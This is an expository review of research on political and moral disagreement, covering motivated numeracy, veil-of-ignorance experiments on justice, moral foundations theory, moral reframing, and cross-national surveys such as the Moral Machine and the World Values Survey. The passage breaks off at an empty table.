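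The researchers suggest that people find it less stressful to approve of a harmful act when they share responsibility for the decision. In the second experiment, participants' anxiety fell during the discussion, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Another possible explanation, based on Greene's theory, is that groups reason more carefully than individuals. But if careful reasoning were the main cause, we would expect more of the change to persist in people's private answers.

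### Whether better reasoners are more divided

Dan Kahan, an American legal scholar, has argued that skill in reasoning can drive political opponents further apart. He, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic tested this claim with 1,111 Americans. They gave some participants the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse | Share that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
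| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column. The cream looks effective to anyone who notices only that 223 is more than 107, but patients who didn't use it did better. People who were good with numbers were more likely to get this right.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures from cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. For some, the correct answer was that crime had fallen with the ban, and for others, that it had risen. People did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and this difference was largest among those who were best with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that partisans who were good with numbers accepted the obvious answer unless it was unwelcome, in which case they checked the figures more carefully. They called this motivated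 numeracy.

Critics point out that, as with biased assimilation, people may recheck figures because the figures conflict with what they already have good reason to believe, rather than out of political loyalty. Better reasoners might do this more consistently.

Attempts to repeat the result have also had mixed success. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative sample of the American public. Their result makes it doubtful that skill with numbers generally makes partisans more biased, though it doesn't show that it makes them less biased.

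Even if Kahan and his colleagues were right about the gun figures, they would have shown only that skilled reasoners disagree more about the effects of a ban. A supporter and an opponent of gun control could misread the figures in opposite directions while caring equally about safety and the freedom to carry a gun.

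## Testing agreement on principles of justice

People in a political dispute usually know which outcome would benefit them, and this can divide them even if they care about the same things. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their own talents, tastes or social position, so nobody can favour a rule because it helps people like himself. Rawls expected reasonable people to go on disagreeing about how to live, but he thought that behind the veil they would all choose the same principle for sharing out income and other basic goods.

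Rawls's answer was the difference principle, which requires making the worst-off people as well off as possible. The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and reached a different answer. He argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society would choose whatever gave the highest average utility, or well-being.

In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) suggest that the two men disagreed because each had to guess what other people would want. They decided to put real people behind a veil of ignorance and see which principles those people chose.

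### How the experiment worked

Frohlich and Oppenheimer recruited university students in groups of five. Each student read a booklet that described four principles:

- Maximize the lowest income (Rawls's principle).
- Maximize the average income (Harsanyi's).
- Maximize the average, but let nobody fall below a floor.
- Maximize the average, but limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

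A group that chose one of the last two also had to set the floor or the limit.

In the basic version, the students took a test on the principles and then practised using them. Four times, each student chose a principle, drew a slip that assigned them to an income class, and earned $1 for every $10,000 of that class's income. This table comes from one of the practice rounds.

| Distribution | Low | Medium low | Medium | Medium high | High | Average |
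|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 | $35,000 | $23,500 |
| 3 | $6,000 | $27,000 | $28,000 | $29,000 | $30,000 | $26,000 |
| 4 | $13,000 | $16,000 | $19,000 | $22,000 | $25,000 | $19,000 |

The averages are weighted by the number of people in each class, which the students did not know. Maximizing the lowest income selects distribution 4, where the poorest get $13,000. Maximizing the average selects distribution 3, though its poorest get only $6,000. A floor of $10,000 rules out distribution 3, and distribution 2 has the highest average of those left. A limit of $16,000 on the gap between the top and bottom incomes rules out distributions 2 and 3, and distribution 1 has a higher average than distribution 4.

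The group then discussed which principle to adopt, for about 25 minutes on average. To adopt one, all five members had to vote for it by secret ballot. The experimenters then picked a distribution that fitted the principle, from a set the students had not seen, and randomly assigned each member to an income class. A student could win up to $40. If the group failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

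### What the groups chose

Frohlich and Oppenheimer report on groups at universities in Manitoba, Maryland and Florida, and on groups that Polish colleagues ran in Warsaw. Of the 88 groups that had to choose a principle, 81 did. Of these, 63 (78%) chose to maximize the average while guaranteeing a floor, ten chose to maximize the average without a floor, seven chose to limit the gap, and one chose Rawls's principle.

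The result held when the researchers changed the design. In some groups, for example, they gave each student a $40 credit and had the group choose how to share losses from it. In six groups they removed every mention of justice, and four still chose a floor.

Later experimenters have also found little support for Rawls's principle. Only 13.7% of participants acted on it in a 2010 experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, and 9% in a 2005 one by Stefan Traub and colleagues.

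The groups agreed much less about how high the floor should be. The table covers the 61 groups that stated it as a plain dollar figure.

| | Groups | Mean floor | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 10 | $11,272 | $2,608 |
| Manitoba | 13 | $10,269 | $2,962 |
| Maryland | 29 | $10,983 | $3,901 |
| Warsaw | 9 | $19,733 | $4,413 |

The lowest floor was $2,000 and the highest $24,000. These differences matter because the floor determines what the principle does. In the practice table, a floor of $6,000 or less selects distribution 3, just as Harsanyi's principle does, and a floor above $12,000 selects distribution 4, just as Rawls's does. (If no distribution reached a group's floor, the rules gave it the one with the highest minimum.)

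If we applied all 61 floors to that table, 5 groups would get distribution 3, 18 would get distribution 2, 16 would get distribution 1 and 22 would get distribution 4. The groups might have set different floors if they had seen these figures first. Still, the principle they had agreed on could produce any of the four distributions. One student noticed this and said that a very high floor was much like maximizing the lowest income.

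The floor reflects how much weight a group gives to the needs of the poorest against other people's earnings, so it is the part of the decision closest to a measure of values. Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked the students four questions about redistribution, such as whether relative equality of wealth is a good thing. Groups' average answers explained about 44% of the variation in their floors. The students still knew their own views on inequality, even though the veil hid their future incomes from them.

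Not all of the variation reflects values. Students may have had different beliefs about the cost of living, or about how much a guaranteed income would discourage people from working, which many groups discussed at length. The Polish students may also have had a different idea of what a dollar could buy.

### What unanimity shows

The rules encouraged agreement. A group that failed to agree lost control over how its money would be shared, though this was a weak incentive. The procedure probably mattered more, because the North American groups could resume discussion after a failed vote. In Warsaw, the experimenters asked for a vote after five minutes and ended the session if it failed. All seven groups that didn't reach agreement were in Warsaw.

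Many of the unanimous votes also involved compromise. In 56 of the 76 groups that reached a unanimous decision, at least one of the five members didn't rank the chosen principle first in their private answers.

These private rankings are better evidence of convergence than the votes. The share of students who ranked the floor principle first was 57% when they first read about the principles, 58% just before the discussion, and 70% after the vote. The chance that two students picked at random had the same favourite rose from 41% to 53% over the same period. In ten other groups, the experimenters announced a floor of $9,900 without discussion. Half of those students ranked the floor principle first beforehand, and half did so afterwards.

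This comparison suggests that discussing and choosing a principle brought the students' rankings closer together. But they gave the second ranking after their group had voted, so some may have ranked the winning principle higher because it had won.

The list of principles may also have steered them. The booklet offered two simple principles and two that combined aims, and one of the combined principles, which included a floor, is an obvious compromise between Rawls and Harsanyi. Groups could propose other principles, and a few did, but the rules excluded strict equality on the grounds that it might be impossible to achieve. The list also left out Robert Nozick's view that justice depends on how people got their money rather than on the pattern of incomes. That view would have been hard to apply in most groups, since their members got their incomes from a lottery rather than earning them.

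The booklet listed Harsanyi's principle in a simplified form, with average income in place of average well-being. An extra $1,000 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so a group that wanted the highest average well-being could sensibly accept a lower average income in return for an income floor. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against Harsanyi.

Nearly all the participants were students, who may not expect to be poor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that the incomes students hoped for did not predict which principles they preferred, but acknowledged that people on welfare, the working poor or successful entrepreneurs might choose differently.

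### Prudence and fairness behind the veil

Behind a veil of ignorance, a selfish person can vote for an income floor to insure herself against drawing the lowest income, and a generous person can vote for the same floor to protect whoever draws it. The veil makes these motives hard to tell apart, as one student noticed: "What's best for society, we'd better figure, is best for us."

Frohlich and Oppenheimer doubt that the students chose a floor only as insurance. They found no relationship between attitudes to risk and wanting a floor, and the students talked about need, incentives and what people deserve. But many also talked about going home with some money. Most groups chose a floor whether or not the instructions mentioned justice, so we can't tell from that choice if they were thinking about fairness or about their own prospects.

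### Whether the veil favours one theory

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), whose second author is Joshua Greene, the psychologist behind the dual-process theory, tested the veil in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants, reported in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*. Some participants first considered a dilemma as if they did not know which of those affected they would be, then judged an ordinary version of it. They made more utilitarian choices about a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a policy for self-driving cars than people who had not done this, and were more likely to give real money to the more effective of two charities. Huang and colleagues ruled out some other explanations, including that people had merely been thinking about probabilities or taking someone else's perspective.

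Unlike the veil, most attempts to make people reflect harder had little effect on their responses to sacrificial dilemmas. This is probably because a veil with equal chances favours one answer. In the footbridge dilemma, someone equally likely to be any of the six people at risk has a 5 in 6 chance of surviving if the stranger is pushed and a 1 in 6 chance if he isn't, so they have reason to prefer the push even if they don't care about the greater good.

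Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialist approaches to ethics. A deontologist could reply that the veil leaves out what matters most, because people who think only about their chances of survival have no reason to consider that it is wrong to use the stranger as a means of stopping the trolley.

Egalitarians might have a similar complaint. The philosophers Justin Bruner and Matthew Lindauer ask in the title of a paper whether an egalitarian would endorse the veil. Someone who objects to a wide gap between rich and poor for its own sake can vote to limit it, but behind the veil this seems to mean giving up possible winnings for nothing in return.

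The design of the veil also affects which principle people choose. Harsanyi gave everyone an equal chance of being anyone, which makes it natural to maximize average welfare. Rawls gave people no probabilities, which makes it more natural to worry about the worst case. Two researchers using different veils could therefore each find unanimous agreement and still disagree about what justice requires.

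### What happens when people learn their place

Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance can remove a real disagreement between groups. *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, by Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, reports two online studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, that asked who should get a scarce ventilator. Older participants opposed giving priority to younger patients, but favoured it when asked what they would prefer if they did not know their own age.

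The researchers describe this as removing a self-serving bias. That probably explains much of it, though older people may also have a better idea of what their remaining years are worth to them. Either way, patients and voters know roughly how old they are, so the disagreement is likely to return once they stop imagining that they don't.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested whether support for a principle survives when people find out where they stand. Some groups chose a principle knowing only that they would do a task for money. The task was correcting spelling mistakes in dense passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. A student who found five mistakes earned $2.50, and one who found ten earned $13. The experimenters then taxed the higher earners to bring everyone else up to the floor. The students did this three times.

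Support for the floor principle barely changed. Of 105 students with complete answers, including some whose groups had the principle imposed on them, 68 ranked it first before they started work and 66 did so at the end. The students who paid the tax were no less satisfied with the principle after three rounds than at the start.

In groups that had chosen their own principle, the students who received money from the others also worked harder over time, and their average rose from 3.7 corrections to 5.4. In groups where the experimenters had imposed the floor, the recipients' average slipped from 3.2 to 3.1. These groups had held no discussion, so the difference may have come from talking rather than from having a choice.

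These results are encouraging, but the groups set their floors before anyone knew who would be paying, and they didn't have to agree on new ones afterwards. A high earner who now wanted a floor of $5,000 and a low earner who wanted $20,000 would both still have ranked the floor principle first. The sums were also small, and the experiment took only an hour or two.

Other experiments suggest that people's position affects what they think is fair. In *Social Position and Distributive Justice*, Swope, Cadigan and colleagues varied how much money people started with and how much power they had over the final division. Those with more of either expected a larger share, though they had done nothing to earn their position.

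Barr, Burns and colleagues (2011) ran experiments in Oxford and Cape Town in which people divided money among four participants. Some participants had earned their starting amounts and others had received them at random. In both cities, relatively well-off people respected differences in starting amounts more when the participants had earned them, while relatively poor people did not make this distinction. The study shows that people of different status can disagree about whether earning money creates a claim to it, but not whether their circumstances caused the disagreement.

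Most rich democracies guarantee some kind of minimum income, but their politicians still argue about how high it should be and who deserves it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer attribute this disagreement to voters knowing their own interests, taking little part in the decision and having little idea what poverty is like. Their experiments suggest that attitudes to redistribution also contribute, since groups that favoured it more set a higher minimum even when nobody knew who would need it.

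## Judging how fixed moral priorities are

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students brought different views about equality to the experiments. Since 2004, Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists have developed moral foundations theory to explain where such differences come from. The theory seems to imply that political opponents' values are too deeply held for information to change.

### The five foundations

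According to moral foundations theory, people are born ready to respond to five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Upbringing and experience then shape how much each one matters to a person. Haidt and his colleagues chose these five by looking for virtues that appear in many cultures and that evolution could plausibly explain.

Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, measured the foundations by asking people how relevant certain considerations are when they decide what is right or wrong, and whether they agree with certain moral statements. The table paraphrases one item for each foundation.

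| Foundation | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Care | Killing a human being can never be right |
| Fairness | How relevant is it whether someone was denied their rights? |
| Loyalty | The government should improve life for our own nation, even if other nations sometimes pay for it |
| Authority | As a soldier, I would obey an order I disagreed with, because that is my duty |
| Purity | Chastity is still an important virtue for teenagers |

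In two studies, 1,613 and then another 2,212 visitors to a research website answered questions about five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals scored much higher on care and fairness than on the other three, while conservatives' scores were more even across all five.

In a third study, people said how much money they would want for secretly doing things like kicking a dog in the head or renouncing their citizenship. Conservatives wanted more than liberals did for acts that violated loyalty, authority or purity. After the researchers controlled for age, sex, education and religious attendance, conservatives also wanted slightly more for acts that violated care or fairness. Whether liberals care more than conservatives about harm and fairness therefore depends partly on how researchers ask.

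Moral priorities differ between more and less conservative people, but the differences are far from absolute. In *Are moral foundations heritable?*, Haidt reports correlations between foundation scores and conservatism of −0.29 for care, −0.43 for fairness, 0.43 for loyalty, 0.55 for authority and 0.54 for purity among 28,596 people. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the more conservative of two people picked at random would have the higher authority score about 68% of the time and the lower care score about 59%, compared with 50% by chance.

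Even these figures are probably too high for the general public. In *Moral foundations and political orientation*, Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues combined 89 samples with 33,804 people and confirmed the basic pattern. But they found weaker links in those samples than among visitors to YourMorals.org, the website where Haidt and his colleagues collect much of their data, partly because the visitors were more interested in politics. The liberals and conservatives most interested in politics are not more alike than the rest, though we would expect them to be if following politics made people's values converge. But strong values may have made them interested in politics.

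In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues used data from 25 populations to develop a revised questionnaire that splits fairness into equality and proportionality. A person who values equality might want everyone to earn the same, and one who values proportionality might want hard workers to earn more. People on the left score higher on equality, but both sides value proportionality, according to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*. So part of the earlier left-right difference in how much people valued fairness was a difference in what they meant by it.

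### From different foundations to endless conflict

In *Warning Bell*, Graham and Nosek (2012) say that moral foundations theory explains why many political disagreements are intractable: liberals and conservatives react to different patterns of moral concern. A correlation between moral foundations and politics is not enough to show that facts won't settle these disputes. People's moral priorities would also have to cause their political views, rather than follow from them, and stay much the same whatever people learned.

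Even then, facts could narrow many disagreements, as they did in the carbon-tax example. The theory also allows foundations to change. Graham and colleagues define "innate" as organized in advance of experience, and compare the genes' contribution to a first draft that experience edits. Twin studies therefore can't settle how fixed moral priorities are. Zakharin and Bates (2022) studied 2,020 people and found that broad moral tendencies are partly heritable, but height is strongly heritable too, and better food has made whole populations taller.

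The two sides' priorities may differ less than early work suggested. Haidt and Graham (2007) wrote in *When morality opposes justice* that conservatives have many concerns that liberals "simply do not recognize as moral concerns". The 2009 results were less stark, since liberals on average gave loyalty, authority and purity some weight. Haidt has since written that care and fairness support most of morality for nearly everyone in the West.

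Partisans themselves overstate how much liberals and conservatives differ morally. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) asked Americans to fill in the questionnaire as a typical liberal or a typical conservative would. They got the direction of the differences right but exaggerated their size, for their own side as well as the other. Correcting this factual mistake could make opponents seem less alien without changing anyone's values.

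The questionnaires have a weakness as measures of priorities, because people rate each concern separately. Someone who gives every concern the top score reveals no priorities, and Haidt found that some people do rate nearly every consideration as highly relevant. A study in Portugal looked at what happens when moral concerns conflict. Dolan (2025) reports in *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* that the study's findings suggest left and right differ in how they rank their values as well as in which ones they hold.

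Some items also measure more than values. The loyalty item in the table, for example, is close to a policy attitude. A person might change her answer after learning that a policy helped her country less than she thought, even if she cared about her country as much as before. *Values in Context* (2024) found that foundations may predict which side people take on an issue better than they predict whether people see the issue as a moral one. If so, the scores may partly reflect political views rather than explain them.

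### Whether morals or politics come first

Kevin Smith and four colleagues tested this in 2017 with a sample of Australian twins who had answered questions about the foundations twice, about two years apart. The twins' foundation scores changed a good deal, while their political attitudes were more stable. Changes in the scores did little to explain changes in those attitudes.

Haidt had reviewed an earlier version of the paper and objected to its measurements. The first survey contained only two questions per foundation, and three of the questions were so poor that his own team had dropped them. He calculated the reliability of these short scales in his own data using alpha, a statistic that is higher when answers to a scale's questions agree with one another. Alpha averaged 0.53, compared with 0.71 for the 20-question version that the researchers used two years later.

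Given these figures, the expected correlation between the two surveys would be only about 0.61 (the square root of 0.53 × 0.71) even if nobody's moral concerns changed. The researchers measured political attitudes with 23 questions, which would involve much less measurement error. Moral foundations would therefore look less stable than political attitudes even if both were equally fixed.

Smith and his co-authors had checked their short scales against the 20-question version and found correlations of 0.73 to 0.88. Haidt pointed out that the long version included the short scales' questions, so some correlation was inevitable. When he filled four columns with random numbers, the average of two columns had a correlation of 0.74 with the average of all four.

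Haidt's objection was a good one, but he accepts that moral concerns can change. He suggests that people may become more compassionate after travelling in a poor country, or more respectful of authority after having children. He expects them to keep their political labels because a label is also a social identity, so it may outlast the values that first made it attractive.

Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, tried to answer the objection with three panels, surveys that question the same people more than once. According to Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals*, the panels included more than 1,000 people from the American National Election Studies, more than 400 Australians and several hundred people from Mechanical Turk. Politics predicted later foundation scores two or three times better than foundation scores predicted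 later politics. The researchers also report that flaws in the questionnaire don't explain the earlier results.

Measurement error can still mislead a comparison of this kind. Suppose a person's morals and politics both reflect the same upbringing, and neither affects the other. If the questions about politics are more accurate than those about morals, the political answers will carry more information about that upbringing and help predict later moral answers. The noisier moral answers will add less to a prediction of later politics. Politics will then seem to shape morals, even though it doesn't. Hatemi himself says that prediction "doesn't prove causation".

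Other panels suggest influence in both directions. PsyPost's *New study indicates Republicans revised their moral beliefs* describes Kidd and Vitriol's finding that Republicans brought their moral beliefs closer to Donald Trump's. *Longitudinal study explores how ideological views reinforce political party support* (Ellwood, 2021) reports on a panel in which people's ideological views mostly shaped which party they supported, and supporting a party modestly changed their views.

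If politics shapes people's moral foundation scores, differences in moral foundations can't fully explain why political conflict lasts, but the conflict may be no easier to end. Hatemi told Penn State that "no amount of information will change an ideologue", though his study didn't test the effect of giving people information. In experiments by Coppock and others, information usually changed partisans' views of the policy in question at least slightly.

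### Prompting people to think analytically

A more direct test is to make people think harder and then measure their moral foundations. Onurcan Yilmaz and Adil Saribay did this in two experiments published in 2017. People prompted to think analytically valued care and fairness more than a control group did, but their scores on loyalty, authority and purity did not change. The researchers suggested that analytic thinking might help reconcile the two sides.

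But the prompt had similar effects on people across the political spectrum, which is parallel updating. The relative priorities of liberals and conservatives would barely converge either. For example, if a conservative scores 3.5 on care and fairness and 3.5 on the other foundations, and a liberal scores 4 and 2, care and fairness make up 50% of the conservative's total and 67% of the liberal's. If both people's care and fairness scores rose by half a point, the shares would be 53% and 69%, narrowing the gap by less than one percentage point.

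Researchers have also tried to prevent reflection. In 2011 Jennifer Wright and Galen Baril reported that conservatives who had to do a demanding mental task gave less weight to loyalty, authority and purity, which made them look more like liberals. That result is in some tension with the idea that analytic thinking brings people's values closer together, since here distraction seemed to do so. In much larger tests published in 2021, Ozan Isler, Yilmaz and Burak Doğruyol found that making people rely on intuition had no effect on their moral foundations.

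The evidence resembles that on sacrificial dilemmas, where small early studies found effects that larger ones mostly did not. Even if a short prompt reliably changed people's answers, that would show only how they answer soon after the prompt. In another 2017 paper, Yilmaz and Saribay found that training in analytic thinking made people more liberal on political questions set in a specific context, but did not change their more stable political opinions.

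### Using the values people already have

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer used moral reframing, a technique that changes the argument rather than people's values. In a study published in 2013, some people read an environmental message about the harm humans do to nature. Others read one about pollution and contamination, which appealed to purity. The purity message made conservatives more favourable to protecting the environment and largely removed the difference between them and liberals.

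In 2015 Feinberg and Willer reported similar results on other issues. Conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage when they read that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans. Liberals became more supportive of military spending when they read that the armed forces help poor people and minorities get ahead. Few people argue this way unprompted. When asked to persuade the other side, fewer than one in ten participants appealed to that side's values.

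The policy attitudes in these studies converged, but that doesn't mean the participants' values did. The simple model shows why. Suppose two people agree that a carbon tax has an effect of +3 on emissions and −2 on household budgets, and at first neither connects it with purity. A message then convinces both that the tax would keep their air and water pure, an effect of +3 on purity.

| | Weights (emissions, budgets, purity) | Attitude before | Attitude after |
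|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Conservative | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

The conservative now supports the tax, and the gap falls from 2.4 to 1.5, though neither person's weights have changed. The message added a belief about the policy's effects. It changed only the conservative's view because the two people weigh purity differently, so its success depends on a difference that convergence would remove.

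Reframing may also work in other ways. A message may make people think more about purity while they answer, temporarily giving it more weight. Patriotic language may act as a group cue, suggesting that conservatives support the policy. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure people's beliefs about the policy and their moral priorities after the message, preferably some weeks later.

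Agreement based on disgust at pollution may not extend far. Someone who supports environmental laws out of such disgust might back a clean-up of rivers but see no reason to pay more for fuel, because carbon dioxide is invisible and doesn't make water dirty.

### Four years of information and argument

A short message or an afternoon's experiment may be too weak to change anyone's moral priorities. Higher education is a stronger test of whether they can change, because it gives people years of reading and discussion. In *College and the "Culture War"* (2021), Miloš Broćić and Andrew Miles used four waves of the National Study of Youth and Religion, which followed young Americans from their teens into their twenties. They examined moral relativism (the view that right and wrong depend on the person or culture), concern for others and concern for social order.

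One study concluded that college made most students' moral concerns more liberal. It also made students less relativist, contrary to a common complaint about universities. The effects were strongest among students of the humanities, arts or social sciences and those who went on to graduate school.

The main difficulty is that people who go to college already differ from those who don't. A teenager who is curious about other ways of life may be more likely both to enrol and to become liberal later. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps, because researchers can account for what they were like before college, but surveys can't measure everything that matters.

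Elizabeth Simon's 2022 study also used British data to compare siblings who grew up together but did not all get degrees. She found that a degree had only a small effect on attitudes, and not always a liberal one, so most of the difference between graduates and non-graduates seems to come from their earlier lives. But siblings can still differ in ways that affect both their education and their politics.

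College also involves more than information. Students leave home, make new friends and learn which opinions earn approval. The stronger effects in the humanities and social sciences could come from the subject matter, the teachers or the students who choose those fields.

If college does move people's moral concerns in a liberal direction, students might become more alike, as the members of each group did in the Colorado discussions. But graduates would also move away from people who never attend, if those people's concerns stay the same. Less relativism could also make compromise harder, since students who become more liberal may become surer that their opponents are wrong. But education doesn't seem to have a large effect on the foundations overall. In the first study by Graham and colleagues, political identity predicted relevance scores about four times as strongly as education did.

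### How settled adults are

In a 2020 paper, Kiley and Vaisey contrasted rival accounts of survey answers and devised a way to test them. They analysed 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed Americans three times at two-year intervals between 2006 and 2014.

The test depends on how well each earlier answer predicts the last one. For example, Ann might answer 2 in the first interview and 4 in the second, while Ben answers 4 both times. If people update their views and keep the new ones, Ann's move to 4 was a real change, and she and Ben should give similar answers in the third interview. If people have settled views and their answers vary around those views, Ann's first answer is as good a guide to her view as her second, so her third answer should be lower than Ben's on average.

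Most of the results were more consistent with settled views than with lasting change. People's answers often changed between interviews, but most changes seemed to be temporary or to come from measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues.

This pattern also fits America in One Room, where participants' policy views had mostly returned to their starting points within ten months. A discussion may shift people's views temporarily without changing the settled position they return to. Still, Kiley and Vaisey studied people living ordinary lives, few of whom would have spent a weekend studying the other side's case. Their results show that lasting change is uncommon in those conditions, but they don't rule out that information can cause it.

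The questions in the General Social Survey mostly concern attitudes and behaviour rather than how people weigh one value against another. The evidence on moral foundations themselves covers shorter periods and gives weaker support for stability. Friesen's follow-up survey in *Generational Change?* found that scores may shift even over a short time. Rehren (2020) found that answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire were about as stable as judgments of sacrificial dilemmas. We might have expected the answers to be more stable if the questionnaire measured something much deeper than opinions about particular cases.

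Which part of a person's outlook seems fixed depends on the measure and the period. Political identity is steadier over a few years than moral foundations scores, at least as researchers have measured them. Adults' attitudes vary from one interview to the next but tend to return to the same level over four years. Moral concerns can change more lastingly between the teens and the late twenties.

Most of these studies measure stability by how well people keep their positions relative to one another. Like Kendall's tau, this measure doesn't show whether people have moved closer together. To find out whether a population's values have converged, researchers also need to track the averages and spread of those values over decades.

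## Reading surveys of moral judgment across countries and decades

Researchers can measure how much people's moral judgments differ by asking the same questions in many countries. Repeating the questions over decades also shows whether the differences are growing. But researchers don't control what people read or hear between surveys, so they can't isolate the effect of better information. If people in two countries gave more similar answers after forty years of better schooling, the cause could be the schooling, rising incomes or a change of government.

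### Forty million choices about self-driving cars

In June 2016 researchers launched a website called the Moral Machine, which asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. Visitors see two pictures, one of the car staying on course and one of it swerving, and click on the outcome they prefer. Each outcome kills one group of up to five characters and spares another. A session has 13 dilemmas. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

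The dilemmas varied nine factors. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists the resulting preferences from strongest to weakest. People preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, people crossing legally over jaywalkers, high-status people over low-status people, the fit over the less fit, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. They also slightly preferred the car to stay on course.

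In dilemmas about age, visitors spared the younger group 49 percentage points more often than the older one, so about 75% of decisions favoured the young. Even for this preference, one of the three strongest, two decisions picked at random would have conflicted 38% of the time if all the dilemmas had been alike. The rate among people facing the same dilemma is probably somewhat lower, because the dilemmas also differed in other ways, such as who was crossing legally.

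About 493,000 visitors also answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. Men, for example, favoured sparing women, though less strongly than women did.

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. People in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for the young, while people in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger preference for women.

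Before forming the clusters, the researchers rescaled the nine preferences so that each had equal weight in comparing countries. This makes patterns easier to find but hides how large the differences are. For example, people in one cluster may care less than average about sparing the young and still usually spare them.

Some of the differences may reflect people's circumstances as well as their values. In poorer countries with weaker legal institutions, people were more lenient towards jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues think this is because people there see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it. Someone who lives where everybody crosses on red may not consider it reckless, even if he dislikes recklessness as much as anyone.

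The visitors also chose to take part. The researchers say these volunteers probably resemble internet users interested in driverless cars more than they resemble their countries' populations. If such people are more alike across countries than their neighbours are, the website's results will understate how much countries differ.

### What a forced choice leaves out

In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected that the Moral Machine made people choose between lives they might not want to rank. When they gave people the option of having a self-driving car treat everyone equally, most people chose it, whether the people at risk differed in sex, age or status.

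Awad and colleagues had pointed out in the original paper that visitors could follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight. Which group this saved varied at random, so over many dilemmas someone who followed the rule would show no preference for young people. But a visitor who thinks age shouldn't matter may still choose the picture in which the child lives, since she has to choose one. Her click can't show whether she thinks the child's age is a strong reason or barely enough to break a tie.

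The Moral Machine forces a trade-off, as a question about values should, but it leaves out the view, held by many people, that a public rule should not rank people at all. A German government commission on automated driving took this view in 2017 and ruled out any distinction based on personal features such as age. People could therefore widely agree on which group to spare and also widely agree that cars should ignore the difference.

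### The same order of cases, different levels of approval

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three trolley dilemmas. Besides the switch and footbridge dilemmas, they used one in which the side track loops back to the main line, so that the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the loop. In every country, approval was highest for hitting the switch, lower for sending the trolley onto the loop and lowest for pushing the stranger.

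Bence Bago and many co-authors published a similar study of 45 countries in 2022. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that people in all 45 were more willing to sacrifice one person in the switch dilemma than in the footbridge dilemma.

The level of approval varied much more. According to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, a 2025 paper, it was significantly lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones in the 42-country study. People in two countries can agree on the order of the cases and still disagree about what to do in each. Suppose 90% of people in one country would hit the switch and 60% would push the stranger off the bridge, while in another the figures are 45% and 15%. In both countries, more people would hit the switch than push the stranger, but most people in the first would push him and most in the second wouldn't even hit the switch.

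The shared order suggests that people in all these countries treat both the number of lives and the way someone dies as morally relevant. That is closer to normative meta-consensus than convergence. Awad and colleagues suggest that the order comes from basic features of human thinking rather than cultural norms, but the 2025 paper points out that they offer no evidence for this.

They also found that people were less willing to approve of a sacrifice in countries with low relational mobility, where friends and partners are harder to replace. One explanation is that refusing to sacrifice anyone makes a person look trustworthy, which matters more to people who can't easily find new friends. If so, some of the variation reflects what people want others to think of them.

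### Four decades of the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their moral and social views since 1981. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used it to test whether countries' values have become more alike. They analysed 40 questions that appeared in all seven rounds, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. For each question and round, they put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and measured the spread of those averages.

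The spread increased on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on seven: whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified, and whether obedience is an important quality in children. The spread on homosexuality was 141% larger in the last round than in the first. People in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more permissive on these questions, while averages in Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

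Jackson and Medvedev illustrate the trend with two pairs of countries. The table shows how the gaps between them changed.

| | Earlier | Later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
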